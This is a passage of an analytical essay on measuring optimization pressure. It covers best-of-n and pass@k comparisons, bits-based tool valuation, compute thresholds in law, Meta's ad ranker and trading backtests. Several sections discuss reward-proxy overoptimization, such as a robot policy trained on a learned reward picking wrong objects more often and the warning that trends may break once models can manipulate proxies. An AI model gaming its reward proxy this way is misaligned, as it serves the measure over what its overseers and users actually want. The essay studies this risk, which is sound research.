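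Tests on a real robot arm gave a similar result. With 120 trials for each condition, the wrong-object rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. This is better evidence than most laboratory studies of proxies have, because the failure carried over from simulation to a physical machine.

For setting a danger threshold, the relative scores of particular bad outcomes can be more informative than the total optimization pressure. Checking these scores requires only a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, but someone has to name the bad outcome in advance, and the starting policy has to produce it often enough to score.

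### Counting attempts by the base model

For language models that solve problems with checkable answers, a best-of-n equivalent seems easy to measure by counting how many attempts the base model needs to match one attempt by the trained model. The usual metric is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with the same models after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models had between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the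 problems at 128 attempts.

The researchers also compared one attempt by the trained model with 256 attempts by the base model. The base model scored far higher for all six training algorithms they tried, so the average best-of-n equivalent of the training was below 256 on those benchmarks.

An average like this can hide large differences between problems. Suppose the base model solves half of the problems 10% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 90% on the easier half but lowers it to zero on the harder half. One attempt by the trained model then solves 45% of all problems on average, which the base model matches with about 20 attempts. The base model needs 22 attempts to match it on the easier problems alone, but has a higher success rate on the harder ones with a single attempt. If both models get the same number of attempts, the base model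 solves more problems overall once each gets at least 33.

This example reproduces the crossing that Yue and colleagues observed. A crossing doesn't mean that training applied little pressure, because the training in this example applied very strong pressure on the problems where it could earn reward.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, cites several reports of the same pattern and attributes it to right-or-wrong rewards. All policies that always answer correctly earn the same reward, whether they use many solutions or only one. Of these policies, the closest to the base policy is the base policy restricted to its correct answers. Its KL divergence from the base policy equals the bits of selection for a correct answer.

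Suppose the base model answers correctly 1% of the time and spreads that 1% evenly over 100 different solutions. A policy that always answers correctly and still uses all 100 solutions equally has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base model, while one that always gives the same correct solution has 9.2. Both policies score 6.6 bits of selection. The extra KL measures lost variety, which does no harm on this problem but may hurt on another where the favoured approach fails.

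Dymetman argues that real training tends to lose this variety because a neural network can only approximate the restricted base policy. As the KL penalty weakens, a narrow approximation that is right 98% of the time beats a more varied one that is right 93% of the time.

A best-of-n equivalent can also depend on whether one matches average reward or the chance of the best answer. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where the base model's response coverage, the average number of attempts needed to get a best possible answer, is at most 6. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm then steadily raises the average reward above the base model's, but it also makes the best answer extremely rare, and the chance of that answer recovers only after a very long time. Repeatedly resetting the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy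 reduces the problem.

Response coverage is an average, so a few hard problems can dominate it. If nine problems need 2 attempts each and a tenth needs 10,000, the average is about 1,002, which is far from the number needed for any of the ten.

A best-of-n equivalent is usable when both models work on the same problems with the same tools, a reliable test identifies correct answers, and the base model succeeds often enough for its success rate to be measured. The spread across problems should be reported along with the average. The equivalent cannot be calculated when the base model never succeeds, and it means little when the required number of attempts is extremely large, since even random text would eventually contain a solution. Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics, but Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems in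 one benchmark and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, whereas a real best-of-n system must identify the correct attempt. If the test it uses to choose can be fooled, generating more attempts may lead it to select a convincing wrong answer, and the base model may not match the trained model however many attempts it gets.

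It is still an open question whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model could find by sampling. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier and answered each problem in one go, without working through a long task with tools. The researchers suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

### Pricing tools and feedback in bits

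KL is infinite when an agent uses a tool that its base policy lacks, and pass@k does not show why performance improved. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, June 2026) offers a measure that can handle tools. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of an AI system, and the sender wants the receiver's copy to produce a particular chess move. If the system gives that move a probability of 1 in 8, the sender needs a 3-bit message. A tool's value is the average number of bits by which it shortens the message.

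When many outputs are acceptable, the system can instead generate numbered candidates, and the sender can then transmit the number of an acceptable one. Identifying one of 32 candidates takes 5 bits. If none is acceptable, the sender has to specify the target exactly, which can take far more bits.

The researchers tried this in five small settings, including the following.

| Setting | What they added | Bits without it | Bits with it | Saving |
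|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A list of legal moves | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move | 3.28 per move |
| Question answering | Relevant documents in place of none | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer | 18.29 per answer |
| Filling gaps in protein sequences | A similar known protein | 200.65 per sequence | 116.80 per sequence | 83.85 per sequence |
| Generating proteins of a given family | Feedback on missing features | 402.99 per sequence | 27.58 per sequence | 375.41 per sequence |

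Bits show improvements that success rates miss when success is very rare. A tool that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ saves 90 bits, even though the system would fail every time in any realistic test, with or without the tool.

The size of a saving depends as much on the baseline as on the tool. In chess, we would expect a saving of 3.28 bits if the model had been giving legal moves only about a tenth of its probability. A model that had already learned the rules would save almost nothing. Even with the list, the system predicted chess moves poorly. It needed 6.55 bits, while choosing at random from the roughly 30 legal moves in a typical position would take about 5.

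Protein feedback saves 375 bits per sequence on average, mainly because the system needs the fallback less often. It found no acceptable candidate for 32 of the 100 sequences without feedback, compared with 2 when it had feedback. A success takes a few bits and a failure takes roughly 1,250, so avoiding 30 failures per 100 sequences accounts for about 375 bits per sequence. A more efficient fallback encoding would reduce the saving even if the feedback were just as helpful.

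Success rates give a much smaller figure for the same feedback. If each of the 32 candidates had the same independent chance of passing, feedback raised that chance from about 3.5% to 11.5%, which is only 1.7 bits per candidate. The assumption is crude, since some sequences are surely harder than others, but the gap between 1.7 and 375 is far too large for that to explain, and exists because the two figures measure different things.

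Qin and Zhang say that comparisons across tasks must also report which targets the system had to reproduce, how strictly the researchers judged success, how much computation the system could use and what unit the bits refer to. For example, a saving of 3.28 bits per chess move comes to about 197 bits over the average game in their sample. They also warn that the value of one component can depend on which others are present, and that their small experiments don't support general conclusions about deployed systems.

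Their bits measure how much more information a system would need before it produced a chosen target. This is not a direct measure of optimization pressure either. It is closer to a measure of capability, because a tool that makes good outcomes easier to specify may make bad ones easier too, and the calculation does not require the system to be pursuing any proxy.

### From the laboratory to deployed systems

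Researchers can make the true objective measurable only by simplifying it. The gold reward model in the 2022 experiments was trained on human preferences, so any error it shared with the humans counted as correct. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that their experiments can't capture the difference between what people label as good and what they want. Gold and proxy models of the same type may also make similar mistakes, which would make the proxy look safer than it is.

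Nothing in these experiments deliberately manipulates the proxies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that their curves could break down abruptly once a model can do so. A smooth curve fitted to weaker models would not predict this. None of the experiments described here used an ad ranker or a trading system.

Most experiments also keep the proxy fixed. Under the 2022 formula, training a new proxy on fresh labels k times during reinforcement learning would add β·d·ln k to the final gold score, provided α and β stayed the same each time. The 2022 researchers did not test this prediction, though it is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on revising proxies.

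The experiments are least informative about catastrophic losses. Their agents fail by giving poor answers or choosing the wrong drawer, and these failures are minor enough to repeat thousands of times. If a catastrophic action never occurs in 512 test episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is still about 0.6%. An agent with a rate just below that could cause thousands of catastrophes over a million tasks.

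## Compute spent on search

Measuring search compute doesn't require a baseline, whereas bits of selection, KL divergence and best-of-n equivalents all require someone to choose one and sample from it. Ad rankers, trading systems and agents all run on processors that somebody pays for, so their owners usually know how many processors ran and for how long. The figure also doesn't depend on the objective's units, such as whether a trading firm counts its profits in dollars or cents.

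Compute is harder to count than it sounds. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing in processor-hours, labeled by type of work. They argue that the simplest version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. Someone must then convert hours on different chips into operations, and an operation isn't a fixed amount of work. In the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter says Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an hour on the same chip can yield very different counts. Errors of this size matter less than the choice of which operations to count.

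### Training, one decision and all decisions

Compute can mean the operations used to train a system, to make one decision or to make all its decisions over some period. The table gives invented figures for a large ad ranker and a coding agent.

| Operations | Ad ranker | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| One decision (a page view or a task) | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁷ |
| All decisions in a year | 10²⁵ (10¹⁴ page views) | 10²⁴ (10 million tasks) |

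The agent uses ten times as much compute as the ranker in training and a million times as much per decision, but the ranker uses ten times as much as the agent over a year of decisions. Training and the first year of use together total 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations for each system. If neither system changes, the ranker's total is well ahead after a second year.

The millionfold gap depends on treating a whole task as one decision. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. If the agent's model has 100 billion active parameters, it performs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and a task of 10¹⁷ operations covers 500,000 tokens. The agent then uses only twice as many operations for one token as the ranker uses for one page view.

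All these figures leave out the compute spent on versions that developers tried and rejected. This omission is serious for a trading firm whose final rule needs almost no compute to run, and it matters for AI companies too. In an example disclosure that Dean and Larsen drew up, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute. Anthropic now publishes a breakdown of its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

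Compute per decision is the closest measure of the search behind a single choice. Total compute is a better indicator of how often the system has a chance to do harm. Training compute is the hardest to interpret, because developers use much of it to teach an ad ranker to predict people's behaviour or to teach an agent's model language.

### Converting operations into bits

Blind sampling gives the simplest conversion. Matching a b-bit result by drawing from the baseline takes 2ᵇ tries on average. If each try uses c operations,

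compute = c × 2ᵇ

For the coding agent in the table, each try is a complete attempt at the task and takes 10¹⁷ operations, so reaching 20 bits takes about 10²³ operations and 30 bits about 10²⁶. If the ranker can score one ad in 10⁸ operations, it could score 10¹⁵ ads with 10²³ operations, enough for 50 bits. Both systems search blindly, but the ranker gets more bits from the same compute because trying an ad takes far fewer operations than trying a software patch.

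In practice the ranker would run out of ads to score. If 33 million ads are eligible and the baseline picks among them at random, choosing the one with the highest predicted value amounts to 25 bits of selection. More compute may improve the predictions, but it can't raise selection by predicted value above 25 bits.

A learned shortcut can reach the same 25 bits with far less compute. Scoring all 33 million ads with the full model takes 3.3 × 10¹⁵ operations. If a crude first stage rates each ad in 100 operations and passes the top 1,000 to the full model, the total falls to about 10¹¹ operations, some 32,000 times fewer. The ranker selects the same ad as long as the first stage never discards the best one.

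Feedback during the search makes a similar difference. Opening a lock with a 20-digit binary code scores 20 bits, however the code is found. If the lock only opens or stays shut, random guessing takes about a million tries on average. If it also shows how many digits are right, one can change a digit at a time and open it within 21 tries.

Gradients can widen the gap much further, because they show how the proxy would respond to a small change in each setting, all at once. Suppose a proxy depends on 100 settings, and each has to land in a window 1/1,024 as wide as its range. Random choices succeed with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If all the settings start in the middle of their ranges and each gradient step halves the error on every one, ten steps are enough, which makes 100 bits per step. Real proxies are rarely so smooth, but computing a gradient for a neural network takes only about three times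 as many operations as running the network once, however many parameters it has. Nudging a billion parameters separately would take a billion runs.

Training can also replace sampling at run time. In an earlier example, training raised an agent's pass rate from 1% to 50%, which the base policy could match with the best of 69 attempts. If an attempt takes 10¹⁷ operations and the training took 10²³, then after about 15,000 tasks the trained agent reaches the same success rate with less total compute, including training, than the untrained one.

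Extra compute may also add no optimization pressure. A ranker that scores every ad twice uses twice the operations and shows the same ad. If we know only that a system used 10²³ operations, we can't tell whether it applied zero bits of pressure or thousands. We would also need to know what each try involves and how the search uses the result.

### Algorithmic progress

As methods improve, the same amount of compute produces better results. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 review by Grace of several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical solver. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much each doubling of hardware raised a program's rating and credited software with the rest of the improvement. Grace considered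 the estimates optimistic, partly because fast-moving problems attract more attention.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency in language models improves about sixfold a year, meaning that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth. The estimate uses a single capability scale for 179 models, which was built from scores on 38 benchmarks without information about dates or compute. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, a model of equal capability would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months, and less than a two-hundredth of today's figure in three years.

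Multiplying old compute figures by six for each year that passes doesn't work, for at least two reasons. First, some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which one design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient. Second, a single capability scale hides differences between tasks. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Since the scale doesn't fully describe even language models, a correction based on it tells us little about an ad ranker.

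Prices have also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates that the cost of solving a problem fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another. A third estimate is that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. Prices partly reflect cheaper chips and changing profit margins, so they can't be used to measure operations. But the falls are large enough that within a year or two, a best-of-1,000 search can cost what a few attempts used to.

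In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to backslashN's post, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post pointed out that "most" allows for the largest models to have used more.

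Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. But it leaves out the optimization pressure from reinforcement learning, when developers train an agent directly on its proxy. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which would increase the risk if the proxy has dangerous errors.

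### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators still use training compute as a legal test. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a general-purpose model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

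The thresholds serve as proxies for capability and risk. The EU Act treats its figure as a sign of "high-impact capabilities". Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American statute to use a compute threshold to judge how advanced and risky an AI system is. The reasoning, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), is that larger training runs produce more capable models, and many capabilities, such as automated hacking, can serve harmful ends.

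In California, crossing the threshold of 10²⁶ operations mostly triggers disclosure requirements. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers above the threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law defines catastrophe by the harm done and uses the compute threshold only to determine which developers must report.

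A common objection to a fixed threshold is that it soon covers too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. He puts leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times the cutoff, and argues that the rule would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Kaplan's disclosure weakens this comparison, since most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the cutoff, and possibly less than the cutoff itself.

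The disclosure also supports the opposite complaint, that a fixed compute threshold misses capable models as algorithms improve. Raising the threshold to spare small developers would make it miss more of them. backslashN worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters could fail for the same reason. A commenter replied that whether they fail depends on how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities need, which could still be more than 10²⁶ operations.

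Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but recommend that regulators update the figure and combine it with other metrics. SB 53 has a revenue test to spare small developers, and it requires the California Department of Technology to review its definitions every year. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says the definition should limit "frontier developer" to those at the frontier. A Michigan bill uses spending instead of compute, though falling prices would weaken that test too. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

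These thresholds probably wouldn't cover an ad-ranking model, however much compute its training took, although neither the EU nor the California law mentions ad rankers. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The EU threshold applies only to models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that predicts clicks and purchases doesn't fit either definition well. Meta calls its ads model GEM a foundation model, but the name doesn't determine its legal status. A lawyer might argue that GEM qualifies because it learns from broad data and helps many smaller models, but those models all serve the same narrow purpose. Most trading models would fall outside both definitions because they are also too narrow.

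Both thresholds also count training compute but not the compute a finished model uses at run time. A developer who has an agent attempt every task 1,000 times and keeps the highest-scoring attempt adds roughly 10 bits of selection per task, but the compute for those attempts doesn't count toward either threshold.

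## Ad rankers in use

Meta has published enough about its ad system to follow a single request through it. When someone opens Instagram and the app has room for an ad, Meta has less than a second to pick one from tens of millions.

The first stage, retrieval, narrows the ads to a few thousand. Scoring every ad with a large model would take too long, so Meta arranges the ads in a tree and the retrieval model follows only the most promising branches. It uses more computation on high-value groups of ads.

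The list then shrinks again before the final scoring. *MARCO* (2026), a paper on predicting conversions (purchases or other actions advertisers want) from Meta's ads, tests lists of about a hundred candidates. Its model preserved 0.38% more of the full list's value than a simpler model. Small errors at this point matter because no later stage can bring back a discarded ad.

Ranking models then predict how this person would respond to each remaining ad. Meta splits the work between two models. The first processes thousands of the person's past views, clicks and purchases in advance and stores a summary. When the request arrives, the second combines that summary with recent activity and the details of each ad. The ads then compete in an auction.

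### What the auction maximizes

The ad with the highest total value wins. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) gives the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a person shown the ad will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking or buying. The quality score depends partly on past user feedback, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025).

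An ad can win even when the person is predicted to be more likely to buy from another advertiser, because the ranking also depends on the bids. Suppose one advertiser bids $20 for a purchase with a predicted probability of 1%, and another bids $5 for a purchase with a predicted probability of 3%. Multiplying bid by probability gives $0.20 for the first ad and $0.15 for the second, so the first wins if their quality scores are equal.

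Meta's models control all three terms, including the bid, and advertisers can't see the values. For housing, employment and credit ads, Meta also adjusts bids to reduce differences in delivery between groups of people. The proxy therefore includes adjustments for other aims, and Meta can change it at any time. Google's auction for its network of partner sites also takes campaign goals into account, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*.

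### Twenty-three bits or almost none

Choosing the ad with the highest total value from ten million amounts to log₂(10,000,000), or about 23.3, bits of selection compared with a random pick. If retrieval keeps 3,000 ads, it accounts for about 11.7 of those bits, and ranking and the auction account for the other 11.6.

This is an upper limit. If retrieval misses the best ads and the winner is only the fiftieth best of the ten million, the choice scores 17.6 bits. The limit itself is lower if we count only the ads eligible to run for this viewer. With 100,000 eligible ads, it is 16.6 bits.

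The limit can also rise without any change to the ranker. Meta says advertisers used its generative AI tools to make more than 15 million ads in a month. If every advertiser replaced each ad with ten slightly different versions, the pool would be ten times as large. The viewer would see much the same ad, but the winner would gain 3.3 bits if the versions' scores differed slightly, and nothing if they tied.

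Last year's ranker is a much stronger baseline than random choice, so it is more useful to compare the old and new rankers' conversion rates than their picks. In March 2026, Meta reported that its new Adaptive Ranking Model had raised ad conversions by 3% for "targeted users" on Instagram.

Suppose 10,000 views produce one conversion with random ads, 100 with last year's ranker and 103 with the new one. The last two rows of the table use the logarithm of how many times more likely a conversion becomes.

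| Baseline | Outcome | Bits | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ad from ten million | Chosen ad's rank by total value | 23.3 | How narrowly does the system select? |
| Random ad from ten million | Conversion | 6.7 | How much does the whole system add? |
| Last year's ranker | Conversion | 0.04 | How much did the new model add? |

The other measures are similarly small for the new model. Its success rate equals what the old ranker would achieve with about 1.03 attempts. Its KL divergence from the old ranker, counting only whether each view leads to a conversion, is about 5 millionths of a nat.

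The random-ad baseline is suitable for comparing ad rankers with trading systems or agents, while an engineer deciding whether to launch a new model needs the baseline in the last row. Neither baseline shows whether the ad changed what the person bought. Measuring that requires a comparison with people who didn't see the ad.

A new model can raise conversions by predicting responses to ads more accurately, without increasing optimization pressure. If predicted and actual responses both follow normal distributions, the average gain from choosing the top-scoring ad is proportional to the correlation between them. Raising that correlation from 0.50 to 0.515 increases the gain by 3%, even though the system still picks one ad from ten million.

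### Meta's compute figures

The Adaptive Ranking Model has about a trillion parameters and responds in about 100 milliseconds. Meta says its complexity is equivalent to about 10 billion operations per token. Language models usually perform two operations per active parameter for each token, so this would correspond to a language model with about 5 billion active parameters. The two parameter counts differ because most of a recommendation model's parameters are entries in lookup tables, and each request uses only a few of them.

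Meta's post doesn't give the number of tokens per request, so the total computation per decision is unknown, but the response time suggests a rough ceiling. If a processor can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and Meta uses 35% of that capacity, as it reports, one processor could perform 3.5 × 10¹³ operations in 100 milliseconds, enough for about 3,500 tokens. Requests probably share processors, which would make the real number lower, but a request that used several processors could exceed this ceiling. The estimate also leaves out the work of summarizing people's histories in advance.

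In August 2026, Meta reported that the training compute for GEM, its largest ads model, had grown fourfold in 12 months. GEM's several thousand processors now run at 20% to 25% of their theoretical capacity, about twice the earlier share. That accounts for roughly a factor of two, and the rest would have to come from more or faster processors and longer training.

Meta gives no total for GEM's training compute either. If it used 4,000 processors, each with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 22% utilization, training would take about two months to reach 10²⁵ operations. There may be no natural point to stop counting, because Meta keeps training its large ads models on new data. It also uses GEM to train hundreds of smaller models that serve users, so GEM's training compute affects each choice of ad only indirectly.

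Meta says its models that learn from people's histories improve steadily with compute and show "no signs of saturation". Each doubling of compute reduces prediction error by about the same amount. Like compute in general, this improvement doesn't measure optimization pressure. More accurate predictions could help advertisers and viewers, or make the system better at finding people who would have bought the product anyway.

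### Selection among versions

More than half of Meta's experiments on GEM use small variants of the model that take less compute. Engineers who launch the versions that raise conversions are also selecting on a proxy, but they use counts of what people did, whereas the auction uses predictions. A version can therefore be selected for reasons its designers never intended or understood.

Suppose engineers test 1,000 versions of an ad ranker. The true effects on conversions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and each test has random error with the same standard deviation. On average, the version with the best result will appear to raise conversions by about 0.46% but will actually raise them by about 0.23%. After twenty such rounds, if the effects compound, the apparent gains total 9.6% and the true gains 4.7%.

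A fresh test of the winner removes this exaggeration. *MARCO* describes several successive launches, each on a separate part of Meta's traffic. Each launch was compared with a randomly chosen group of users who did not get the new model, and every one raised the measured outcome. This is good evidence that the model improved that outcome, but we can't tell from it how many other versions failed before launch.

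Each round in the example applies about 10 bits of selection to the versions, so twenty rounds apply about 200 bits. Together, the rounds raise conversions by less than 5% because the versions differ so little. We can't add these 200 bits to the 23 from choosing an ad, because they measure selection among versions of the ranker rather than among ads.

### What the reported gains leave out

Meta's published gains vary widely. The table includes figures from reports and summaries of Meta's quarterly results by Belcourt, VectorShift and the trade publication PPC Land.

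| Change | Reported rise in conversions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 | 5% on Instagram, 3% on Facebook Feed | Meta |
| Pilot of a new ranking model, third quarter of 2025 | More than 2% on Instagram | PPC Land |
| Adaptive Ranking Model, since late 2025 | 3% for "targeted users" on Instagram | Meta |
| Adaptive Ranking Model, first quarter of 2026 | 1.6% on major Facebook and Instagram surfaces | Belcourt |
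| Learning from people's histories, with other model changes | 6% on Instagram, 3% on Facebook, cumulative | Meta |
| Generative Recommender and user-understanding models, second quarter of 2026 | 15.7% on Facebook | VectorShift |

These gains can't be added together because some overlap. For example, the models that learn from people's histories are part of GEM. The 15.7% gain shows that an update can gain much more than 3%, though even that amounts to only 0.21 bits per conversion.

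Meta's engineering posts on these systems give no margins of error and do not report how many experiments failed. The post on the Adaptive Ranking Model doesn't identify the "targeted users" or give their share of Instagram's users. None of the posts reports whether viewers were glad to see the ads or how many of the extra conversions the ads caused.

The last omission could hide a drop in the number of purchases caused by ads. Suppose an old ranker shows an ad to 1,000 people and 20 of them buy, including 10 who would have bought anyway. A new ranker shows it to 1,000 people who are more interested in the product, and 25 of them buy, including 17 who would have bought anyway. The number of viewers who buy rises by 25%, but the number who buy because of the ad falls from 10 to 8.

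### Conversions that ads cause

Randomized experiments can separate these two quantities. The platform withholds an advertiser's ads from a random group of people and compares their purchases with everyone else's. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 such experiments on Facebook to test whether statistical adjustment could replace randomization. The researchers had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of how that user would respond.

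Statistical adjustment greatly overestimated the effect of ads. For outcomes late in the buying process, mainly purchases, the experiments showed a median increase of 5%, while the better of two statistical methods estimated 24%. For early outcomes such as page views, the figures were 29% and 83%. The ad system shows ads to people who are already likely to respond, and Facebook doesn't keep enough data on each auction to correct for this afterwards. Relative to showing no ad, a 5% increase is 0.07 bits per purchase.

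*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) compares the effects found in experiments with a common industry count. The count credits an ad with any conversion within seven days of a click on it. Across 2,226 results from large American campaigns between November 2019 and March 2020, the count was on average 1.33 times the number of conversions the ads caused. The ratio was 1.2 for e-commerce, 1.5 for retail and 2.0 for travel.

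The count was too high, but it ranked campaigns well. Its rank correlation with conversions caused per dollar was 0.89, where 1 means the same order. An advertiser who used the count to decide whether a campaign was worth its cost would have disagreed with the experiment in 12% to 20% of cases. Correcting the count with a model trained on other experiments reduced this to between 8% and 12%.

This is fairly reassuring about using clicks to compare campaigns, but less so about the ranker. The correlation is across whole campaigns, whereas the ranker chooses who sees each ad, so within a campaign it could still favour people who would buy anyway. Detecting overoptimization would require measuring the conversions caused by ads under weaker and stronger rankers, and these experiments measured them only under the system Facebook used at the time. The experiments also predate GEM and the Adaptive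 Ranking Model.

The relation between the count and the true effect may not be stable either. When Gordon and colleagues trained their correction on campaigns from 2019 and applied it to campaigns from early 2020, it explained 60% of the variation in caused conversions per dollar, compared with 81% when they trained it on 2020 campaigns. The Christmas shopping season may account for some of the difference. Of the three researchers, Moakler works at Meta, and the other two used to work there part-time and now also hold positions at Amazon.

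Amazon uses a version of their method in its ad measurement. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) explains that experiments give unbiased but noisy estimates, so the company combines them with models that divide the credit for a purchase among the ads involved.

Since April 2025, Meta has also let advertisers change the proxy by choosing "incremental attribution", which directs ads towards conversions that a model predicts the ads will cause. This proxy is closer to what advertisers want, but it is still a prediction, so the ranker will also favour ads whose effects the model overestimates. Lee's *Incremental Attribution on Meta*, an article for a company that sells ad measurement, adds that Meta can count only the sales it can see, so it may miss purchases on Amazon or in shops. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that an experiment avoids this problem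 if it compares the groups' total purchases, wherever people make them.

Even a perfect count of the conversions that ads cause would not measure profit. An advertiser can lose money on a sale that an ad caused, and some of the sales that ads cause may be ones that another advertiser on the same platform would otherwise have made.

### What viewers want

A randomized holdout measures what people buy, not whether they wanted to see the ad. A feed ranker, which chooses posts instead of ads and has no bids in its score, gives better evidence of what viewers want to see. The distinction between feed and ad rankers may become less clear, since Meta hopes to build a single model that ranks both posts and ads.

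Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied Twitter's feed ranker in February 2023. Around that time, the ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, leaving out ads. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

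Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranker increased time on the platform, but people rated its choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher on average than the recent tweets, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Its tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

The researchers also built a feed from the tweets that each person said they valued most. They kept about half of some twenty tweets, which is roughly 1 bit of selection. Even so, the feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, it became less partisan mainly by removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, so stated preferences may be an imperfect proxy too.

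Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and their immediate reactions may not last. Another study of feed ranking, on Facebook and Instagram, found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents over up to three months. The comparison with recent tweets may also understate the ranker's influence. People tend to follow accounts that the ranker shows them, so over time it also affects the chronological feed that served as the baseline.

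## Trading systems in use

A trading firm finds out sooner than an ad platform whether its proxy worked, because the profit or loss appears in its accounts. By then, optimization pressure has acted both when researchers chose a trading rule by backtesting many candidates on past prices and when the system running that rule chose orders in the live market. Choosing the best backtest is a form of best-of-n, and finance researchers worked out how much this selection inflates scores about nine years before Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments with language models.

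### The best of a thousand worthless rules

The usual score for a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean excess return divided by the standard deviation of the excess return. Excess return is what the trading rule earns above the return on a safe asset, such as a government note. A rule whose excess return averages 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 8%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.

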